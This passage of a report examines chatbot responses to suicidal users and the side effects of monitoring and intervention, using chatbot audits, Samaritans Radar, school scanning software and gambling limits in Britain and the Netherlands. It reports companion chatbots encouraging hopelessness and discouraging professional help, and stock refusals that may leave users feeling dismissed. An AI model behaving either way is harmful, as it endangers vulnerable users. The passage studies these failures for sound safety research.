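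Transluce also found that, apart from banners, consumer apps were not generally safer than the same models accessed through the developer interface. Audits usually use the developer interface, so they miss the banners but otherwise seem to be a fair guide to what users see.

Single-message tests can miss large differences between models. In Anthropic's tests on single messages that showed clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.5, 98.6%. In tests with several turns, the figures were 56% and 86%. Anthropic also had both models continue real conversations about mental health struggles or suicide that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 36% of these and Opus 4.5 in 91%. Anthropic has since replaced both models.

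Companion apps, in which the chatbot plays a friend or another character, do much worse than most general-purpose chatbots. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between deployed chatbots and simulated users. Half of the simulated users had suicidal thoughts without a specific plan, and half had an explicit plan. A model marked each harmful chatbot behaviour, such as encouraging hopeless beliefs or discouraging contact with other people.

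| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85% to 93% |

Crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots.

Indirect signals do not explain these failures. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those with an explicit plan, where the signs were plainest. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which denied a chatbot full marks if it missed even one message about planning, but GPT-5.5 scored 100% under the same rule. Recognising the risk did not ensure a safe response either, since Grok 4.3 fully recognised it in 85% of its conversations and still behaved harmfully in most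 of them.

Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but a single model applied them to the transcripts. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the large gap between the best and worst chatbots.

### Real conversations with Ash

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened when real users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, showed signs of risk. Four of the six researchers work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The model that talks to users can suggest crisis services, and a separate classifier checks for signs of suicide risk or self-injury.

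The researchers took a random sample of 20,000 conversations, and an AI judge assessed each one four times. They flagged a conversation from the September 2025 half of the sample if at least one assessment was positive, and one from the December half if at least three were. They set aside any flagged conversation that Ash's classifier had already caught, and clinicians reviewed the other flagged conversations.

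| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| AI judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Ash's classifier had already caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash gave no crisis services | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The three misses all involved self-injury without clear suicidal intent. Stamatis and colleagues report them as 3 out of 800, or 0.38%. This understates how often Ash missed real risk, because the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk and 456 that they did not review. Ash missed 3 of the 80 confirmed cases, or 3.8%. The second layer is still well worth having, because the classifier would have done much worse alone. It missed all 80 of those cases, out of at most 536 (80 + 456), which is a miss rate of at least about 15%.

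The true number of misses could also be higher than three. Clinicians saw only conversations that the judge had flagged, so they would never see one in which both the judge and Ash had overlooked the risk. Both are language models and could easily overlook the same hints, which can be very indirect. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and levels of risk, and the classifier did not respond when the user later relied on the code alone.

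The researchers looked for hidden misses among the 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged in only one or two of its four runs, and found none. Clinicians also reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from the full 20,000. Six involved a risk, and Ash had offered crisis services in all six. This suggests that misses make up no more than about 0.5% of all conversations, which could still mean 100 misses in the 20,000. Six cases are also too few to show how reliably Ash responds to a user at risk. The 95% confidence interval for the share of at-risk conversations in which Ash offers crisis services runs from 54% to 100%.

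The audit can't show what users did next. It counts a conversation as a success if crisis services appear, whether or not the user contacts them. It counts another conversation as a failure because Ash listed no services, although Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone.

### What happened to users afterwards

The findings that Kelly and colleagues summarise in their review are also about what chatbots wrote, not whether users sought help or harmed themselves. Of the 29 papers they reviewed, 20 only audited chatbots' replies. Two developed chatbots or ways to evaluate them, one tried to get round chatbots' safeguards, and the others combined several approaches. Kelly and colleagues call for studies that follow people over both the short and long term. Their search covered generative AI chatbots and ended in December 2025, so it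 would not include any trial published since.

The companies' published results also concern the chatbots' replies. OpenAI reports that clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Clinicians agreed with one another on such ratings only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that the rate of undesirable replies in everyday use had fallen by 65%. These are substantial improvements in an intermediate outcome, but the results don't measure how many users contacted a helpline, told a friend or later attempted suicide.

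### Whether to hand over or keep talking

Without such data, people disagree about whether a chatbot that recognises a crisis should direct the user to human help and stop there, or continue the conversation.

The case for handing over at once is that long conversations can go wrong. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. In the study by Liao and colleagues, companion apps acted as a substitute for professional care about twice per conversation when users had suicidal thoughts, and almost six times when they had a plan. However, only four of the study's six experts accepted its definition of this behaviour.

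Continuing to talk could also deepen a user's reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but this doesn't show whether talking through a crisis strengthens attachment. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died. Her case shows that a user may confide only in a chatbot, which is a strong reason to encourage users to tell someone else. We can't know whether an earlier or firmer referral would have led her to do so.

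The main objection to referring users elsewhere is that they can feel rejected. GPT-4o mini often told people in crisis that it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that stock replies like this may make users feel dismissed and less willing to seek help, but they did not measure either effect. The other evidence is anecdotal. For example, a respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* gave up and went to sleep after repeated advice to call a helpline, and the Ash user's urge passed.

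Caution can also make a chatbot less useful to people who are not in danger. Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash and several general-purpose models on 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had ranked by risk. Ash directly answered 5% of the very low-risk questions, while three GPT-5 models directly answered all of them. A student or a worried parent might get nothing useful from Ash. But GPT-5.1 also directly answered 79% of the high-risk questions, while Ash directly answered none.

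A chatbot can refer a suicidal user to a crisis service and keep talking with them. If someone is in immediate danger, getting them to emergency help should come first. Otherwise, the most defensible approach for now is to offer a crisis service in the first reply, ask whether anything is putting the user off contacting it, and continue the conversation while refusing dangerous requests. The referral has little downside, and ending the conversation could cut off the only support the person has at that moment. This advice applies only to chatbots that do well in long conversations. For a companion app that behaves harmfully in most of them, an early handover is probably safer.

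A company could test this approach while still referring every flagged user to a crisis service. It could randomly assign these users to a reply that gives the referral and ends the discussion of suicide, or to one that gives the same referral and continues the discussion. Because ending the discussion might do harm, the trial would need independent safety monitoring and a rule for stopping early. A week later, the company could ask both groups whether they had contacted a service or told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, and how much they had relied on the chatbot since. Even these intermediate outcomes would be informative, because the Koko and Dutch trials reached different results on whether discussing people's reluctance to use a helpline gets more of them to use one.

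A study measuring suicide attempts would need about 13 million flagged users, under the assumptions used for the first Koko exchange. ChatGPT might flag that many users in about three months, or longer if it flagged many of the same people each week.

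## Checking whether users resent or avoid the system

Most detectors depend on what users reveal, so a system that people distrust can lose the information it needs. Some users complain about being monitored or flagged. Others evade the system by rewording messages, withholding details or entering false ones, but otherwise carry on as before. Still others stop mentioning their problem because they fear the consequences of disclosing it.

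Complaints are easy to count, and a user who complains is still in contact with the service. Evasion lowers the detector's sensitivity, but the service may still notice the user in another way. For example, if a gambler deposits £4,900 to stay under a £5,000 threshold, the operator can still see their late-night losses. Silence can do more damage, because users who no longer speak up also lose the help they would have got by doing so before the detector existed.

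### How silence can outweigh the benefit

Suppose 1,000 users of a support service have suicidal thoughts, and 600 of them talk about them there. Those who stay silent have a 10% risk of harming themselves. Those who talk get some support, which lowers their risk to 8%. The service then adds a detector that flags 90% of those who talk, and an intervention that lowers flagged users' risk from 8% to 7.2%.

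| | Users who talk | Users flagged | Users who harm themselves | Share of these never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 600 | 0 | 88 | – |
| Detector, nobody falls silent | 600 | 540 | 84 | 54% |
| Detector, 200 fall silent | 400 | 360 | 89 | 71% |

In the last row, slightly more people harm themselves than before the launch, although the detector is as accurate as ever and the intervention still works. The detector lowers the average talker's risk by 0.72 percentage points, and talking had already lowered it by 2 points. Anyone who falls silent loses both, so the programme does net harm once the share who fall silent exceeds:

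0.72 ÷ (2 + 0.72) ≈ 26%

The better the existing support, the fewer people have to fall silent to cancel out the programme's benefit. If talking had brought no support at all, silence could erase that benefit but not make the programme harmful. The calculation also assumes that the people who fall silent are at average risk. If those in the most danger are the most afraid of the consequences, the limit is lower than 26%.

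If users stop disclosing distress, flags will fall, and a manager might think that fewer users are in distress. In the example, flags fall by a third. Two signs would suggest that users are hiding distress. Harm does not fall along with the flags, and more of it happens to people the system never flagged. A service can check for this only if it has records of harm for all its users. The VA's figures fit this pattern, since most suicides among its patients were by people who had screened negative. But some of those patients may have answered honestly and become suicidal later.

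### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

Many people already hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports two online surveys of American adults. Among respondents who had been suicidal, 38% in one survey and 37% in the other had withheld it from a clinician. The surveys also asked about depression, abuse and sexual assault. Among people who had withheld any of the four, the most common reasons were embarrassment (more than 70% in both surveys) and not wanting to be judged or lectured. Another common reason was wanting to avoid a difficult follow-up, such as having to take medication or see a therapist.

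Fear of an intervention can change what people say. In *I just held it to myself*, an interview study of people who had suicidal thoughts during pregnancy or after birth, one participant played down thoughts of self-harm because she expected to be committed to hospital over her screening results. Another told her therapist about her suicidal thoughts but not about her plan. A screening programme would have recorded both as lower risk than they were.

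Uncertainty alone can stop people from speaking openly. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a university counsellor because they were studying outside their home state and didn't know the reporting laws. Users might therefore tell a service more if it explains exactly what triggers an alert and who receives it. The explanation might also frighten some users off, so the service should test it.

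Some users may have turned to chatbots because confiding in them seemed to carry no consequences. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems. They most often turned to AI because they feared burdening loved ones, being judged or setting off consequences they could not control, rather than because they lacked access to care. An alert to a relative could cause what these users wanted to avoid. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is voluntary, which reduces the problem, but the people most afraid of being a burden may never switch it on. Leaving users alone with a chatbot is not clearly safer, since respondents who had been suicidal in the past year reported more harmful replies and more reliance on the chatbot.

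These studies explain why people keep quiet, but none compares disclosure with and without automated monitoring, so we can't use them to estimate how many users would keep quiet because of a new detector.

### Samaritans Radar

The British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched a free Twitter tool called Radar on 29 October 2014 and suspended it nine days later. When someone a subscriber followed tweeted a phrase such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to", Radar emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. Samaritans says it wanted to give people a second chance to see a worrying post from a friend.

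The followers had agreed to take part, but the people Radar monitored had not, and nobody told them. According to the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, the tool was analysing more than 900,000 accounts by its second day. Critics feared that bullies and stalkers would use the alerts to find people at their most vulnerable. The BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reported that some users mocked Radar's false positives, and some said it made people with mental health problems feel more vulnerable.

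People from the mental health community on Twitter warned that users would censor their own tweets and lose a place where they found support. Samaritans responded by apologising, deleting all the data and closing Radar permanently in March 2015. Radar is good evidence that monitoring without consent can make people angry enough to end a programme, but nobody measured whether users actually censored their tweets, which is the more important question.

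### Software that scans pupils' writing

Many American schools use software that scans pupils' documents, emails and chats for signs of self-harm or violence. False alarms are common. In 2025, the Associated Press analysed records from a school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where the monitoring company Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 from homework.

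The same investigation found that nearly 500 alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led the authorities to have pupils assessed in hospital against their will 72 times, or about once for every seven alerts. Some of those pupils may have been in danger. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl and held her overnight after the software flagged what her family described as a joke.

Pupils hear about such cases, and some change what they write. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, about six in ten pupils whose schools monitored them agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because of it. This comes closer than anything from Radar to showing that monitoring stops people from speaking openly. However, the question covered thoughts of every kind, and a pupil who no longer types about suicide on a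 school laptop may still tell a friend or use their own phone, so schools need to know whether pupils tell anyone at all.

### Complaints about ChatGPT switching models

When OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to a different model in September 2025, some users complained that ChatGPT had replaced their chosen model without telling them. Many preferred GPT-4o's warmer style and felt the company was treating adults like children. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT switched models one message at a time and would tell users which model was answering if they asked.

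The complaints don't show whether the switch helped or harmed people at risk. Users who were never at risk had good reason to object, and users in a crisis may have been too preoccupied to complain. OpenAI could learn more by checking whether users it had switched later returned to the subject, started a new conversation with milder wording, or stopped talking about their distress. A user who works out which phrases cause a switch can easily avoid them.

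### Financial checks on British gamblers

In Britain, the Gambling Commission's financial risk assessments, which flag gamblers in financial difficulty, provoked years of opposition before any operator had acted on a flag. When an online customer's net deposits pass a threshold, a credit reference agency checks the customer's borrowing records for defaults, serious or multiple arrears and debt management plans. The check doesn't estimate the customer's income or affect their credit score. The operator then decides how to respond, for example by sending less marketing or helping the customer set a deposit limit.

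The Commission's pilot began in September 2024 with a group of the largest online operators. Rhodes (2025), in *Financial risk assessments pilot*, explains that they sent the agencies details of accounts that had passed the spending thresholds in an earlier period. The second stage involved about 1.7 million assessments of 860,000 accounts. The agencies completed 97% of them without anyone contacting the customer, compared with the 80% that the government had predicted. The Commission expects to assess just under 3% of active accounts, so the share of accounts that need something more, such as a document check, is:

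0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, or about 0.1%

Some of these customers had registered with an initial instead of a full name, and others had recently moved. Customers under 25 were harder to match than older ones, which is awkward because the Commission considers them high-risk and sets lower thresholds for them.

The 97% figure shows that the check is easy to carry out, but not how customers would react to operators acting on the results. In an update on the pilot, *Financial risk assessments pilot*, Rhodes (2026) confirms that no operator acted on an assessment. The pilot therefore tested friction and not harm, and customers could hardly resent or avoid a check that they didn't notice. Rhodes also objects to press reports that the assessments were already driving people to illegal sites. Operators had been asking for documents for other reasons, and some customers may have blamed the new system for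 those requests.

The pilot gave some support for checking big spenders. They were two to four times as likely as comparable consumers to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the past year. But people default for many reasons, so we can't tell from these ratios what share of flagged customers gambling has harmed. The agencies' results also differed. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, says this is most likely because agencies underestimate a customer's difficulties. If so, the system will miss customers in difficulty more often than it wrongly flags others.

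### What the opponents objected to

Almost all online operators opposed the financial risk assessments, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Gambling Commission to Introduce Financial Risk Assessments for High-Spending Customers* (2026). Bettors objected too, and a petition on the UK Parliament website gathered 103,537 signatures. Operators and the racing industry lose income if heavy bettors cut back, but some of their objections are sound. The law firm Wiggin, in *Financial risk assessments to be introduced in stages*, argues that operators still don't know what to do with a flagged customer, especially if one agency flags the person and another doesn't. Wiggin also complains that operators will see only a red, amber or green rating, but the Gambling Commission says they will also get information on defaults, arrears and debt management plans.

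Surveys suggest that many bettors will refuse to hand over documents. In a *Racing Post* survey of 10,400 people, reported by Gaming Intelligence, 17% of UK respondents said operators had asked them to undergo an affordability check, and 55% of those asked had refused to provide documents. *Gambling reform plan sparks outrage as two-thirds of punters vow to revolt* (Sledge, 2026) reports a later industry poll in which 65% said they would refuse. *Racing Post* respondents may not be typical of gamblers, and people don't always do what they tell a pollster. More importantly, both surveys asked about handing over documents, which the new checks are supposed to make less common.

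The British Horseracing Authority's *BHA statement regarding Gambling Commission announcement on financial risk assessments* (2026) cites a more relevant figure. In a survey the Commission ran in 2021, 66% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable with a credit agency accessing their information for an affordability check. A check that requires no effort from customers can therefore still bother them. The statement also quotes an industry projection that 80% of racing bettors asked for documents (96,000 of 120,000) would refuse, well above the 55% who reported refusing in the *Racing Post* survey.

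People do not always resent an intervention. Most of the Swedish gamblers surveyed about a phone call from their operator found it a good experience, although customers who refused to talk were probably less likely to answer the survey.

### The July 2026 decision

On 7 July 2026, the Commission decided to introduce the assessments in stages, starting with the largest operators. The thresholds appear in the Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026):

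| Net deposits that trigger an assessment | Aged 25 and over | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | More than £5,000 in 24 hours | More than £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final stage | More than £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | More than £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

Fewer than 0.5% of customers exceed £5,000 in 24 hours. In the early stages, the Commission won't punish operators for failing to act on an assessment, as long as they meet their existing duties. This gives them time to avoid overreacting, for example by closing every flagged account, but it also means an operator could run thousands of checks without helping anyone.

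Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*, reports that by mid-November the Commission had named the groups working on the details and planned to confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year. Critics had complained that the Commission made its decision without publishing the independent evaluation of the pilot. The Commission has since promised to release its evidence, methods and full dataset, according to The Straight's *UK Gambling Commission to release financial risk evidence*. Those data can't fill the largest gap, because nobody in the pilot received an intervention. The Commission should collect data on customers' reactions from the first day of the first stage.

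### What to measure

An organisation should record opt-outs, appeals and complaints as a share of the people who could have made them, separately for unflagged users, correctly flagged users and wrongly flagged users. To tell correct flags from wrong ones, it can ask users whether the flag was right, as Koko did, and have trained staff review a random sample. Ten complaints from 10,000 flagged users may be a good result, but the figure means very little if those users didn't know they had been flagged and so couldn't appeal.

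Evasion is often visible in the data. If customers are avoiding a £5,000 threshold, deposits will bunch just below it after the launch, which would also make a regression discontinuity study at that threshold unreliable. On a chatbot or social platform, evasion would show up as a sudden drop in the phrases that trigger a flag and a rise in milder or coded wording.

It is harder to measure whether users have stopped mentioning suicidal thoughts, because the detector can't count what they no longer say. The organisation needs an anonymous survey, preferably run by an independent body, before the launch and several months after it. The survey should ask whether people have had suicidal thoughts and whether they mentioned them on the service. Suppose 10% of respondents report such thoughts both times, but the share of all respondents who had them and mentioned them falls from 6% to 4%. The disclosure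 rate among people with suicidal thoughts has then fallen from 60% to 40%. A count of flags alone couldn't distinguish this from a fall in distress. The survey should also ask whether people told anyone else, since someone who stops confiding in a chatbot and talks to a friend may be better off.

Staggering the launch across sites, with the same survey at each, is better than making a single before-and-after comparison. Organisations can also run a small test of how being identifiable affects people's answers. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, alternated between giving British military personnel in Iraq an anonymous questionnaire and one that collected contact details. A school or health service could assign the two versions at random and explain on the identifiable one that certain answers will lead to a call. If fewer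 people report suicidal thoughts on that version, the difference is an estimate of how many would hide them because they expected an intervention. The anonymous version should still list sources of help, because nobody can follow up the answers.

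## Checking whether the harm moves elsewhere

Some users respond to an intervention by moving to another service, where the organisation that flagged them can no longer see them. Displacement occurs when harm falls on the monitored service but rises on another one, which cancels out some or all of the benefit:

net effect = harm avoided on the service − harm added elsewhere

Suppose the customers of a licensed gambling site lose €100,000 a month. A new limit cuts their losses there by €30,000, or 30%, but they lose a third of that money on illegal sites with no protections instead. Their total losses fall by €20,000, so the true reduction is 20%, not the 30% in the operator's records.

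A euro lost on an illegal site may also do more harm than one lost on a licensed site, because the illegal site won't block deposits or honour a self-exclusion. If it does twice as much harm, the €10,000 that moved counts as €20,000, and the net benefit shrinks to 10%. If it does three times as much, the benefit disappears. The people who move may be the ones with the worst gambling problems, so a small improvement for most customers could hide serious harm to a few.

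### The Dutch deposit limits

On 1 October 2024, the Netherlands introduced a limit on net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) at every licensed gambling site. When a customer's net deposits with one operator pass €700 in a calendar month, or €300 for customers under 24, the regulator expects the operator to block further deposits until the month ends. The operator can lift the block if it has good reason to think the customer can afford the losses. Customers can't decline this limit, unlike the voluntary limits that operators prompt them to set.

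In the Kansspelautoriteit's *Measurement of effects on online gambling*, the Dutch gambling regulator compared the periods before and after the change:

| Per account | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Net deposits above the limit | 9.7% of accounts | 3.8% in October 2024, 2.2% in March 2025 |
| Average monthly loss | €116 | €81 |
| Losses above €1,000 a month | 3.9% of accounts | 0.9% of accounts |

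The further fall in early 2025 may have come from enforcement, since the regulator challenged operators that February over how they were checking customers' finances. More accounts now lose about €300 or €700 a month, which suggests that some customers gamble up to the limit. Figures per account can't show what these customers do next, which matters for judging whether the harm has moved elsewhere.

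### One player with several accounts

The limit applies separately at each operator. If a customer used to deposit €1,200 a month at one site and now deposits €600 at each of two, they no longer exceed the limit. Their average loss per account has halved, but they gamble as much as before. Someone with three accounts can deposit €2,100 a month without any check.

Some players seem to be spreading their gambling across sites. The number of accounts used each month rose from 1.18 million in late 2024 to 1.29 million in early 2025, and the Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Najaar 2025* (2025) attributes part of the rise to the limit. By late 2025 it had reached 1.38 million, but the number of players had not risen, according to the Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026). Tupikova (2026), in *Ksa Market Report Shows Dutch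 Licensed Gambling Shrank in 2025*, reports the same pattern for early 2026.

Most players don't need to spread their deposits across sites. In the second half of 2025, 60% visited only one licensed site. But the average for all players was 3.2 sites, so the other 40% must have averaged about 6.5. Some of them may have been looking for welcome bonuses or better odds rather than avoiding the limit.

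The regulator also estimates how much each player loses across all licensed sites:

| Period | Average monthly loss per player |
|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | €160 |
| Second half of 2024 (limit in force for the last three months) | €146 |
| First half of 2025 | €117 |
| Second half of 2025 | €124 |

Between early 2024 and late 2025, the loss per player fell by about 23%, while the loss per account fell by about 37%, from €116 to €73. Measuring loss per account therefore exaggerates the improvement, but players do seem to be losing less on licensed sites.

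The small rise in late 2025 is weak evidence that the effect is wearing off. Total losses on licensed sites barely changed (from €600 million to €602 million), so nearly all of the rise comes from a fall in the estimated number of players, from 850,000 to 810,000. That estimate depends on a panel of about 6,000 people who let a research company record the websites and apps they use, and only about 300 of them gamble online. Even in a random sample, a count that small has a margin of error of about 11%.

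### Whether the money went to illegal sites

The figures per player still leave out losses on illegal sites. In an average month in late 2025, an estimated 480,000 people gambled only on licensed sites, 20,000 used both kinds and 30,000 used only illegal ones. Licensed sites reached 91% or 95% of players, depending on whether the regulator includes those who used both. The number using only illegal sites had risen from 19,000 six months earlier, but the estimates come from a panel with 300 gamblers, where the rise was from roughly 10 people to 17.

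Illegal sites take a much larger share of the money. Since they don't publish accounts, the regulator estimates their revenue from how often people search for them on Google. Nederlandse Loterij, a state-owned company that competes with illegal sites, proposed this method. The regulator checked it and considers it suitable for following trends, but the estimates have changed a lot from one report to the next. The October 2026 figures come from *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026).

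| Date of the regulator's report | Licensed share of revenue, earlier period | Licensed share of revenue, later period |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 51% (last quarter of 2024) | 49% (first half of 2025) |
| April 2026 | 56% (first half of 2025) | 53% (second half of 2025) |
| October 2026 | 54% (2024) | 59% (2025) |

Licensed sites appeared to be losing market share in the first two reports but gaining it in the third. The estimate of their share for the first half of 2025 rose from 49% to 56% between two of the reports. In the interim, the regulator had found implausible swings in searches for three illegal sites, suspected that the sites were manipulating the numbers, and removed them from the data. Tupikova (2026) reports in *KSA Chairman* that the regulator's chairman, Michel Groothuizen, was still using the older estimate in September 2026, when he said that half of every euro goes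 to illegal sites.

A method this unstable could easily miss a substantial shift to illegal sites. Licensed sites' revenue fell by €97 million between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. If a third of that had moved to illegal sites, their revenue would have risen by about €32 million. The revision of the licensed share of revenue from 49% to 56% alone cut the estimate of illegal revenue by about €145 million, from €617 million to roughly €470 million.

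The regulator concludes that people on illegal sites lose considerably more than people on licensed ones. Its estimates for late 2025 imply a loss of about €1,800 a month per user of illegal sites, compared with €200 per user of licensed sites. If that is roughly right, a few thousand heavy gamblers switching to illegal sites would matter more than you would expect from the 91% or 95%. But the €1,800 comes from dividing one uncertain estimate by another. It would be too high if the regulator undercounted users of illegal sites, which could happen because people who agree to let a company track their browsing may be less likely than most to gamble illegally.

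### What the deposit limits caused

The limits probably caused most of the fall in losses on licensed sites. The share of accounts above the limit dropped from 9.7% to 3.8% in the month the rules began, three months before the gambling tax rose from 30.5% to 34.2%. There was no general slump either, since licensed online gambling in the EU grew by 11% in 2025. The comparison slightly overstates the limits' effect, because the European football championship had raised betting in the summer of 2024.

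It is much harder to say whether the limits drove people to illegal sites. Higher taxes could have had the same effect if licensed operators responded by paying out less in winnings. The tax rose again in January 2026, to 37.8%, and new sponsorship bans took effect in 2024 and 2025. The Ministerie van Financiën en Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026) concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the tax from those of the other changes. It also notes that the licensed share was falling before the first tax rise.

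The timing gives little support for a mass move to illegal sites. Once the regulator had removed the three suspicious sites, estimated illegal revenue grew steadily, much as it had in earlier years. A large shift in October 2024 should have produced a jump, although a smaller shift could have gone unnoticed.

All these figures measure money, not harm. A population survey comes closer to measuring harm because it can cover people wherever they gamble. In the spring of 2025, about six months after the limits began, 9% of Dutch online gamblers had questionnaire scores indicating a high risk of gambling problems, the same as a year earlier. The share at moderate risk had risen from 9% to 11%. Lower losses on licensed sites had therefore not yet led to a visible fall in gambling problems, though the survey can't show whether the figures would have been worse without the limits.

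### The argument over a limit across all operators

In its annual report for 2025, the Kansspelautoriteit says the new rules may be pushing players towards illegal sites, and calls this worrying because those players have much less protection. But it defends the rules, which have reduced extreme losses as intended.

Licensed operators often argue that strict limits send customers to illegal competitors, a claim that also came up in the British dispute over financial checks. Operators can't prove this from their own accounts, because they lose the same revenue whether a customer moves to an illegal site or stops gambling.

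A public-health assessment would start with the number of people who have gambling problems, not with licensed sites' market share. By that standard, limits could be worthwhile even if the licensed share fell, as long as fewer people were harmed overall. A high licensed share would not be reassuring if licensed sites were causing most of the harm. The Trimbos-instituut's *Overzicht onderzoek gokken 2025* (2026), an overview by a Dutch public-health institute, covers population surveys and addiction-treatment figures as well as the regulator's market reports.

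The regulator is helping the justice ministry to prepare several new policies, including a single deposit limit across all operators, which Germany already has for online sports betting. The limit would stop customers from depositing more by opening extra accounts. It looks feasible, because Dutch operators already check a national self-exclusion register whenever a customer logs in. But it would not apply to illegal sites, and might make them more attractive to heavy gamblers, who could no longer spread their deposits across licensed ones. The Netherlands should therefore find a better way to measure illegal gambling before it introduces such a limit, or poor data will lead to the same argument again.

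### Users who leave a chatbot

People can switch chatbots even more easily than gambling sites, since many chatbots are free and need no deposit. A user who dislikes being interrupted with crisis messages could move to a companion app that doesn't show them.

Nepal, Liao, Stamatis and their colleagues did not follow users from one chatbot to another, so their audits can't show how often users move. The complaints about ChatGPT switching models show that some users dislike being interrupted, but not how many left or where they went.

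Switching could be dangerous. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, 17% of conversations with GPT-5.5 included five or more harmful behaviours, against 77% with Replika. Suppose a new interruption cut the first figure to 10%, but some users left for an app as bad as Replika. The average user would be worse off once the share who left exceeded:

(17 − 10) ÷ (77 − 10) ≈ 10%

This is only an illustration. Some users who leave may turn to a friend or a crisis line, which is the purpose of the interruption. A company therefore needs to know both how many users stop using its chatbot and where they go.

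### How to measure displacement

To measure displacement, researchers need data from outside the service on both the people who got the intervention and a comparison group. If gamblers who got the intervention lose €30 a month less on the site than the comparison group but €10 a month more elsewhere, a third of the reduction on the site is displacement.

Bank records can cover many operators. Danske Bank's trial of messages to gamblers, for example, tracked its customers' gambling payments rather than their play on one site. But a bank can't see payments from accounts at other banks, and it may not recognise payments to illegal sites that pass through an electronic wallet, use cryptocurrency or carry a misleading merchant name. If customers moved to those sites undetected, they would appear to be gambling less.

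Linking accounts would show how many people spread their gambling across licensed sites. Dutch operators already send play data to a secure database under pseudonyms, but nobody can match one person's pseudonyms at different operators. An independent body could replace these pseudonyms with one code per person. The regulator would then know how much each player loses across all licensed sites without relying on a panel of 300 gamblers, although it still couldn't see illegal gambling.

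Follow-up surveys can ask about illegal sites, debt and gambling problems, but they need to include people who have closed their accounts. Some respondents will hide illegal gambling, so surveys work best alongside bank records. The Dutch government repeated its population survey in 2026 and compared the results with those from 2024 and 2025, according to a ministerial letter in 1848.nl's *Onderzoek Deelname aan kansspelen in Europees Nederland; meting 2026* (2026).

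To create a comparison group, a regulator should randomly choose which customers get a new limit first and apply it to them at every licensed site. If the limit started at some operators before others, customers who reached it could move to operators that hadn't started yet. Losses would then fall at the first group of sites and rise at the second, making the limit look more effective than it was.

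For chatbots, researchers could use a panel like the Dutch one, which records visits to websites and apps. They would need explicit consent and a much larger panel, since few members of a general panel would mention suicide to a chatbot in any given month. With the chatbot company's help, they could see whether members who received a crisis message used another chatbot more over the following weeks than similar members who received no message. They would still have to ask members how they were, because a record of visits can't show whether someone is safe.

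## Deciding how much evidence to require before intervening

An organisation that tried to collect all this evidence in advance could spend years measuring before it helped anyone, so it has to decide what it must know before it intervenes and what it can find out afterwards. A compromise between acting at once and testing first is to require more evidence for interventions that are more intrusive or harder to undo. This is the most defensible approach, but most current laws require only a written procedure, not proof that it benefits anyone.

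### The case for acting now

California's legislators argued for acting quickly when they passed Adam's Law, a 2026 act on children's use of companion chatbots. They named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Raine's parents say in *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, that companies released these products to children with "vastly inadequate protections". Buffy Wicks, who co-wrote the law, calls children's safety non-negotiable. On this view, a company whose product may endanger children should add protections now, even if nobody has measured how well they work.

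In its analysis of a companion bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that no one fully knows how turning to chatbots instead of people affects children.

The argument works best for a helpline number, which costs almost nothing to show. If showing it prevents even a few deaths, waiting two years for trial results would lead to avoidable deaths and save hardly any money.

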